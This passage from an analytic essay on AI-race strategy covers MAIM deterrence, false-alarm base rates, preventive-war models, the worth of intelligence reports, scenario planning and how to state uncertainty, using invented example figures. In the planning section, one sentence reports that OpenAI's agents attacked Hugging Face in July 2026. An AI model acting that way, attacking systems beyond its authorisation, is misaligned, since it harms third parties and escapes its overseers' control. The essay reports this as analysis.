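| Visibility | Each side can see missiles coming | Sites may be hidden and abilities hard to judge | This affects any race, and inspections would help |
| Knowing who attacked | Clear | AI could imitate another country's methods | Sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it |
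| Surviving a first strike | Very likely | Unclear | MAIM stops a project and does not depend on retaliation |
| Success of the strike | Very likely | The victim could rebuild or move its work | Data centres and chip supply chains are fragile |
| Shared understanding | Strong | Few governments think in these terms yet | Attitudes will change as officials grasp the stakes |

The replies on attribution and retaliation are the strongest because they correct a misplaced comparison. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States did not wait for Iran to attack.

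They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a destructive enough cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, partly agrees in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He notes that an exact line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, while a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away.

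But a vague line is a different problem from poor information. A state that takes down a power grid knows what it has done, and its victim notices the blackout. With an AI project, the state making the threat may not know whether its rival has crossed any line.

A threat deters only if restraint makes an attack less likely. Suppose a state that builds a dangerous project has an 80% chance of being sabotaged, and a state that holds back has a 10% chance. Building then raises the risk by 70 percentage points. If bad intelligence raises the second figure to 50%, building adds only 30 points, although the threat is just as severe. Deterrence can therefore work when the line that triggers an attack is vague, but not when rivals attack states that hold back nearly as often as states that build.

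### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more basic problem in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try to complete it.

Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, an attempt costs 10, and sabotage does nothing worse than end the project. The state will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90%. If rivals detect four projects in five and four in five of their attacks succeed, that chance is 64%. If a successful attack also did 60 worth of other damage to the state, the threshold would fall to about 56% and the state would hold back. But threatening further damage makes escalation more dangerous.

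Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a determined racer. Threats aimed at a recursion could push the racer towards less risky methods, and protecting its data centres would use up money it could have spent on research. They also think that a state would confirm its hostile intentions if it protected its data centres and refused to talk. The first two points are reasonable. The third is weak, because a state that only wanted to keep its commercial AI running would also protect its data centres against threatened sabotage.

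Uncertainty about a rival also affects the dispute over who is the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a bid for total power. Self-defence justifies the threat only if the rival is making such a bid, which outsiders find hard to establish.

The threat of retaliation could also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Mueller argues that retaliation in kind would not worry a state that was losing the race, because it might be willing to sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to cripple a stronger one. Covert attacks are hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish,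 though an attack small enough to hide may achieve less.

### How often a warning would be false

Suppose an agency watches 400 AI projects, of which 20, or 5%, are threatening. Its warning system flags 80% of the threatening projects and 10% of the rest, which makes 16 correct alarms and 38 false ones. Only about 30% of the flagged projects are therefore threatening. Halving the false alarms to 19 would raise that share to about 46%, so most alarms would still be false. Catching all 20 threatening projects without reducing false alarms would raise it only to about 34%.

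The answer also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all projects that are threatening.

| Share of projects that are threatening | Chance that a flagged project is threatening, with 10% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 14% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% |
| 20% | 67% | 80% |

No project has yet produced superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a base rate for AI. Sabotage would also destroy evidence, because nobody could learn whether a project stopped early would have become dangerous. The projects an agency can observe are probably not typical, since governments have the most reason to hide threatening ones. A rival that learns which signs trigger an alarm can avoid them, which changes the rate.

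The system's accuracy would be just as uncertain, because the agency could not test it on projects whose true nature was known. The system that detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949 also gave many false alarms, but laboratories could check air samples for debris within weeks. An alarm about an AI project has no equivalent check unless inspectors or a source can get inside.

A second source of evidence would help a good deal if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. A project that both flagged would then be threatening about 77% of the time. Chip counts and satellite photographs of the same data centre are not independent, because a harmless project that needs many chips will look suspicious in both.

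A government might still act on an alarm that is usually false. Let *p* be the chance that a project is threatening, *L* the loss if nobody stops a threatening project, and *W* the loss from sabotaging a harmless one. If sabotage always works and causes no loss when the target is threatening, it is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. For a flagged project in the example, *L* has to be more than about 2.4 times *W*. For an unflagged project, *p* is about 1.2%, so *L* has to be more than about 86 times *W*.

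A government that thought a rival's superintelligence 100 times worse than a mistaken attack would therefore sabotage all 400 projects, with or without its warning system. Between nuclear powers, *W* includes some risk of nuclear war, which is the best reason to expect governments to be more careful. But in this calculation, intelligence does little to restrain a government that is frightened enough.

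### Striking without proof

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies how poor detection can cause preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it fears a stronger rival later. Earlier theories held that a large, rapid shift in power was enough to cause such a war. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace lasts. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish it before its rivals can respond. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

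In an example with invented numbers, state A can secretly build a project at a cost of 10. If A completes it, A gains 50 and state B loses 50. B can strike first, which always stops the project. B loses 15 by striking, and A loses 25 whether or not it was building anything. While A builds, B has some chance of obtaining proof. With proof, B strikes, because losing 15 is better than losing 50.

If B's chance of getting proof that A is building is above about 53%, A's best choice is not to build, and B has no reason to strike. If the chance is only 20%, A would build if it expected B to wait for proof, and neither side can settle on a predictable choice. In the only stable outcome, A builds about 35% of the time, and B strikes about 71% of the time when it has no proof. A is not building in 70% of those strikes.

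This example partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, since B needs reasonably good but not perfect detection to keep the peace. It also counts against them, because they and their colleagues rely on sabotage being fairly easy. If B lost only 5 by striking, it would be willing to strike on a 10% suspicion, and nine out of ten strikes without proof would hit an innocent state. A smaller loss from striking makes B's threat more believable, but it also makes attacks on thin evidence more attractive. If B lost more than 50 by striking, as it might against a nuclear power, B would never strike and A would always build.

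Uncertainty can also discourage war. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, another modelling study, drops the common assumption that states know when power will shift. Instead, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Shifting power still causes wars in this model, but less often than in earlier models. This may be because a government has less reason to fight now if it is unsure whether its rival will pull ahead. The effect is weaker for AI if leaders expect a sudden jump, because they could then infer little about the next step from past capabilities.

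### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that peace depends more on what leaders believe about the pace of AI progress than on its true pace. He writes of a state attacking to halt a rival's "real or imagined progress". Leaders' confidence in their assessment therefore affects the decision to attack more than the chance that they are wrong.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, argues that even a state with human-level AI could not safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the rival could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike in real conditions. If he is right, a rival's breakthrough would harm a nuclear power much less than MAIM's supporters suppose. But a government that didn't believe him might still attack.

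Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to oversell what its AI will do. He admits that Washington has little influence over this compared with companies, which attract investment by making bold claims. He also doubts that China necessarily wants to stop American progress. Its leaders might let the Americans reach human-level AI first and count on using the technology better, in which case sabotage would defeat their purpose.

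Leaders can also be wrong about who would win if sabotage led to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each side could judge the balance of power differently, and both might go to war expecting to win. A state might even misjudge its own strength if a hidden cyberattack had already damaged its systems.

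Rendall and colleagues nevertheless give several reasons to doubt that preventive war over AI is likely now. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end a rival's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed, or if an AI race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. So better information about a rival would not always make an attack less likely. Clear evidence of whether a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would prevent attacks on harmless projects, but if it was, the evidence would also remove the doubt that had been holding the government back.

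RAND researchers have since proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks on it. A spare data centre is useful whether the rival is two months behind or two years ahead, so this strategy needs much less intelligence about the rival than MAIM. But, as Mueller pointed out in his earlier chapter, a state cannot protect itself as fully as possible and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. Under MAIM, Beijing might see those spare data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance.

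## How can a state choose a strategy when it cannot know?

A government that can't find out how close its rival is can still work out what it would lose under each option if the rival turned out to be close, or far behind. It can use the same calculations to estimate how much another intelligence report is worth.

### The price of a report

A government could pause its most advanced AI work to make it safer, race, or hedge by continuing at a moderate pace while spending more on safety and defences. The losses below are invented figures in billions of dollars.

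| Option | Loss if the rival is close | Loss if the rival is far behind | Average loss if there is a 30% chance that the rival is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Hedge | 4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Race | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Hedging has the lowest average loss, at $2.6 billion. A government that knew how close its rival was would race against a close one and lose $3 billion, or pause against a distant one and lose nothing. With a 30% chance that the rival is close, its average loss would be $0.9 billion. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $1.7 billion, which is the most the government should pay for any report on the question.

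Real reports are worth less than perfect ones because they are sometimes wrong. If a report is right 80% of the time, the government should hedge when it indicates that the rival is close and pause when it indicates that the rival is far behind. The government's average loss is then about $1.84 billion, so the report is worth about $760 million, less than half as much as a perfect one. A report that is right 56% of the time or less is worth nothing, because the government would hedge regardless of its finding.

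Uncertainty that nobody can remove lowers the most that intelligence can be worth. The government wants to know whether the rival will be close by the time a pause ends, which depends partly on experiments the rival hasn't run. If a complete account of the rival's laboratories today would predict that correctly only 80% of the time, no amount of spying is worth more than $760 million.

These calculations assume that the rival doesn't find out about the report and react. They also depend on the losses, which are guesses too. If the loss from pausing beside a close rival were 8 instead of 10, pausing would become the best option, so a study of how much harm losing the lead would do might be more useful than another report on the rival. Pruet and colleagues list technical questions whose answers would most help officials think about AI and international security. The questions include how the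 cost of training and running frontier models will change, and how much computing it takes to reach important levels of capability. Researchers can work on both without a source inside a rival's laboratory.

### When the 30% is itself a guess

Hedging is the best choice in the table for any probability between 25% and 86%, so a dispute over whether the probability is 30% or 60% does not affect the decision.

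The choice is harder if the analysts can say only that the chance is between 10% and 50%, because pausing is best at the low end. If 10% and 50% are equally plausible, the overall chance is still 30% and the government should still hedge. But a study that settled which figure was right would be worth $600 million. The government would pause at 10%, losing $1.0 billion, and hedge at 50%, losing $3.0 billion, for an average loss of $2.0 billion instead of $2.6 billion. If the analysts are sure the chance is 30% and only luck decides the outcome, the study is worth nothing.

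Another way to choose uses no probabilities. The state picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what an option loses and what the best option would have lost in the same situation. Pausing has a regret of 7 if the rival is close, and racing has a regret of 8 if the rival is far behind, while the worst regret from hedging is only 2. The rule's weakness is that it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. If the chance that the rival is close were only 2%, a state following the rule would still hedge, at an average loss of about 2, when pausing would lose 0.2.

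People do compare rough guesses with thresholds in this way. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a survey on AI and national security in which 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They could answer without agreeing on the probability or even stating one.

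### Buying for a future nobody has forecast

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that governments should expect their long-range forecasts to fail and buy accordingly. He pointed to the American stock market, which thousands of clever people study with good data and a single goal, yet few professional fund managers beat the average for long. National security analysts have worse data, and their subjects lie to them. Dates are especially hard to predict. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices barely moved in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

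His argument is about forecasts years or decades ahead, so it doesn't rule out extending an AI trend by a few months. But weapons and data centres last for years, so planning them requires longer forecasts. The United States designed its Abrams tank to fight the Soviet army and then sent it to Iraq, where fuel was hard to deliver and enemies buried bombs in the roads.

Danzig gives five pieces of advice, which the table applies to AI.

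| Danzig's advice | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|
| Decide faster, and leave some choices until late | Fund a cyber-defence system now, and choose its AI model just before delivery |
| Make production flexible | Keep engineers on contract who can adapt defensive software within days |
| Prefer adaptable equipment | Buy software that works with any company's models |
| Build more for the short term | Rent some chips for two years instead of planning a data centre for twenty |
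| Keep several competing approaches | Fund laboratories that use different methods, even if some of the work overlaps |

Danzig also wants the Pentagon to be able to buy equipment in response to events as well as on a fixed schedule. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80% of American deaths in Iraq between mid-2005 and early 2008. All the main types had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could survive them. The objections had some merit, since the vehicles tipped over more easily and were useful only in a kind of war that military leaders hoped would soon end. Danzig complains about how long the Pentagon took to settle them. He would give the defence secretary a second, much faster procurement system for emergencies.

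An AI plan can work the same way, with a test result as the event, so officials would not need to know anyone's lead. A government could choose a simulated break-in to a company network that no model has yet completed, and decide today that after the first success an emergency fund will start paying hospitals and power companies to repair their networks. Downloadable models have matched the best closed ones on cyber tasks four to seven months later, so the first success by a closed model might give about that much warning before a downloadable model can do the same.

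Chatham House, the London think tank, recommends something similar for international bodies: crossing an agreed red line would set off a prepared response, such as threat reporting on AI-designed biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) suggests replacing dates for AGI with "signposts", such as an AI system that can automate research or work alone for long periods. Such signposts are harder to use, because people can argue for months about whether research has been automated. Any trigger will also miss a rival that keeps its best model private.

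### Thousands of futures at once

By the early 1980s, companies such as the oil firm Shell were planning for several scenarios instead of one forecast. Danzig approves, but adds that scenarios help people judge strategies rather than supply them. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that any small set of scenarios is an arbitrary choice. Ten yes-or-no questions about AI already produce 1,024 possible futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed using software to generate hundreds, thousands or millions of futures, including some that look implausible.

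The method is designed for deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the odds or even on how the system works.

1. Analysts list the possible strategies, and the things nobody can pin down, such as how fast a rival's research is moving or how well it can copy.
2. Software calculates how each strategy does in every combination.
3. The analysts look for the combinations in which a strategy does badly, and describe them as simply as they can.
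4. They repair the strategy, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a change of course to go with it, and run the software again.

Leaders consider probabilities last, when they ask whether the conditions that would defeat the strategy are likely enough to matter. That is easier than predicting the future. In the three-option example, they need only judge whether there is more than a 25% chance that the rival is close.

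Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, apply a much smaller version of this approach to American policy. Jake Sullivan is the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds, and three of them show that the right policy can reverse from one world to another.

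| Decision | Superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing | Superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing | AI levels off, easy to copy, China racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on technology | Tighten chip controls as far as officials can enforce them | Protect chips, model weights and key staff | Chip controls help less and might backfire |
| Slowing down for safety | Only by a fragile agreement with China | The United States could do it alone fairly comfortably | The United States has to match China's pace |
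| Sharing models | Guard the weights against theft | Give allies selective access | Perhaps publish safe versions |

Sullivan and Feldman tell policymakers to pick the scenario they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then protect themselves in the scenarios where the United States would be most exposed. Policymakers should ask which policies work in several scenarios and which they could reverse. By that test, export controls are safer than publishing a model's weights, because a government can lift the controls later but nobody can recall the weights. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one scenario to another, such as rivals copying new abilities faster than before, and update the odds.

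Picking the most likely world still requires a prediction, and one of the three questions is about China's intentions, which are among the hardest things for an agency to learn. RAND's objection to small sets also applies to the eight worlds. They leave out, for example, whether people can control a superintelligent system, although Sullivan and Feldman say they would add that question if superintelligence came within reach. But the framework is useful in an argument because people using it have to say which world they have in mind.

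### Planning for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, note that the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Policymakers could have foreseen the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take.

Chorev and Joel Predd want officials to accept that they can't know how AI will develop. Officials should work out which events a president could have to respond to within a few years, face the trade-offs those events would bring, and find practical steps to take now. For a sudden Chinese breakthrough, that might mean deciding in advance who would test the model, which networks to defend first and what to say to Beijing. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes related work on "no regret" investments, which benefit a society whether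 or not a particular risk appears. Repairing a hospital's software is one example, since it helps protect against both criminals using today's models and a foreign state using next year's.

A little evidence suggests that such planning helps. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a LessWrong post, urges people who work on AI policy to prepare detailed actions for the moment when the subject suddenly dominates politics. Its author reports hearing that plans inspired by the advice were very useful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This praise is second-hand, concerns the author's own idea, and comes from people who had already chosen to plan.

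#### What the worst case costs

A government that plans for the worst may help to bring it about. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* describes how two sides that can only guess at the balance of power will each build up quickly to avoid being vulnerable if the worst happens. The United States did so during the missile gap. A rival that sees the new weapons cannot tell that they were only a precaution.

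Money spent preparing for the worst AI scenario can't be spent on pandemics, conventional forces or schools, each of which has its own worst case. Under the invented losses, if there is a 30% chance that the rival is close, a government that assumes it is close and races will lose $6.5 billion on average, compared with $2.6 billion if it hedges.

A government that assumes the worst may also face two worst cases that call for opposite actions. It should hurry if the worst outcome is a rival with overwhelming power, but if the worst outcome is an AI that nobody can control, hurrying makes it more likely. Chorev's later work makes the first outcome look less likely. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he says that the United States and China will find it harder than they hoped to turn an advantage in AI into dominance, because both will still depend on other countries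 for resources and markets.

Most of these objections apply to acting as if the worst had already happened. Chorev and Predd mainly ask for plans, which cost little and give a rival less to fear. Their title is more alarming than their argument. The distinction between planning and acting is clear for a checklist or an exercise, but much less clear for a stock of chips or a team that breaks into foreign laboratories.

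### Why waiting isn't neutral

The opposite mistake is to wait for evidence when the delay costs more than the evidence is worth. In the example, waiting a year for a perfect report makes sense only if the delay costs less than $1.7 billion. For the 80% report, the limit is $760 million.

States also make other decisions before they can know. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which deter an attack because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. In that scenario, when the last submarine first went on patrol, the science would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. By the time the navy could be sure of this, it would have paid for the submarines.

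The Federation of American Scientists' report summarises a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and company staff in September 2025. They disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive, but broadly agreed that the uncertainty strengthened the case for planning early. That is right for cheap preparations but doubtful for expensive ones, since equipment bought early for the wrong future is wasted. Danzig's advice to speed up some decisions and delay others handles this better. A state can wait until the last month to choose which model to install and lose almost nothing, but it has to train people to repair networks in advance, because nobody can do that in the week after an attack. Danzig is still impatient with delay on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says the Pentagon doesn't need a wake-up call and that it has "to get out of bed".

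### How to report what nobody knows

All of these methods depend on analysts being honest about what they don't know. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticized governments for relying on exact figures that nobody has reason to believe. In March 2010, for example, the Congressional Budget Office told Congress that a health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski recommends showing how the range of possible answers widens as the assumptions weaken. He calls the underlying principle the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

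The estimate that China lags by four to eight months in released models shows what this would look like. The table assumes that American companies' private models are two months ahead of their public ones.

| What the agency assumes about unreleased Chinese models | Real gap |
|---|---|
| They are two months ahead of the public ones, as in America | 4 to 8 months |
| They are up to four months ahead | 2 to 10 months |
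| Nothing | At most 10 months, and China could be in front |

The first row is the one most likely to reach a newspaper, and it rests on an assumption that nobody has checked.

Describing probabilities in words makes the problem worse, because people read the same words differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled in a 1964 essay that a 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) credits Kent with seeing the danger of overconfidence decades before psychologists measured it, although he also believed that world politics was knowable and hoped for a science of prediction. American intelligence agencies now assign numerical ranges to such words, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80%.

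Friedman (2014), in *War and Chance*, defends numerical probability estimates even though they are subjective and no one can remove the uncertainty around most big foreign-policy decisions. An agency should state its confidence separately from the probability, so that a leader can judge whether to seek more intelligence. "A 30% chance, low confidence" suggests that one good source could move the figure to 10% or 50%, so more collection may be worthwhile. "A 30% chance, high confidence" means that the agency has seen nearly all the available evidence, and the leader should decide.

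An agency should also name the evidence that would change its mind. The mistaken 2002 American estimate on Iraq, which Langan Riekhof and Lin quote, stated flatly that the country "has continued" its weapons programmes. Had the estimate listed what its writers would expect to find at particular sites, each empty site would have counted against it. For a rival's AI, an honest summary might read like this:

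> Released Chinese models trail ours by four to eight months (high confidence). If unreleased models are included, the gap is probably between two and ten months (low confidence). A strong score by a Chinese model on a test its developer could not have prepared for, or a source inside one of the developer's laboratories, would change this estimate. We cannot find out by collecting intelligence whether the developer's next training method will work.

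Officials may dislike ranges, and some will quote whichever end suits them. But they can also pick whichever agency's exact figure suits them, as they could in 1960 with three forecasts of Soviet missiles. A range also gives information that a single number leaves out. An official who reads "two to ten months" can see that a two-week delay for extra testing is safe at either end of the range, while a three-month pause is unsafe at the low end. One who reads "six months" would think both were safe.
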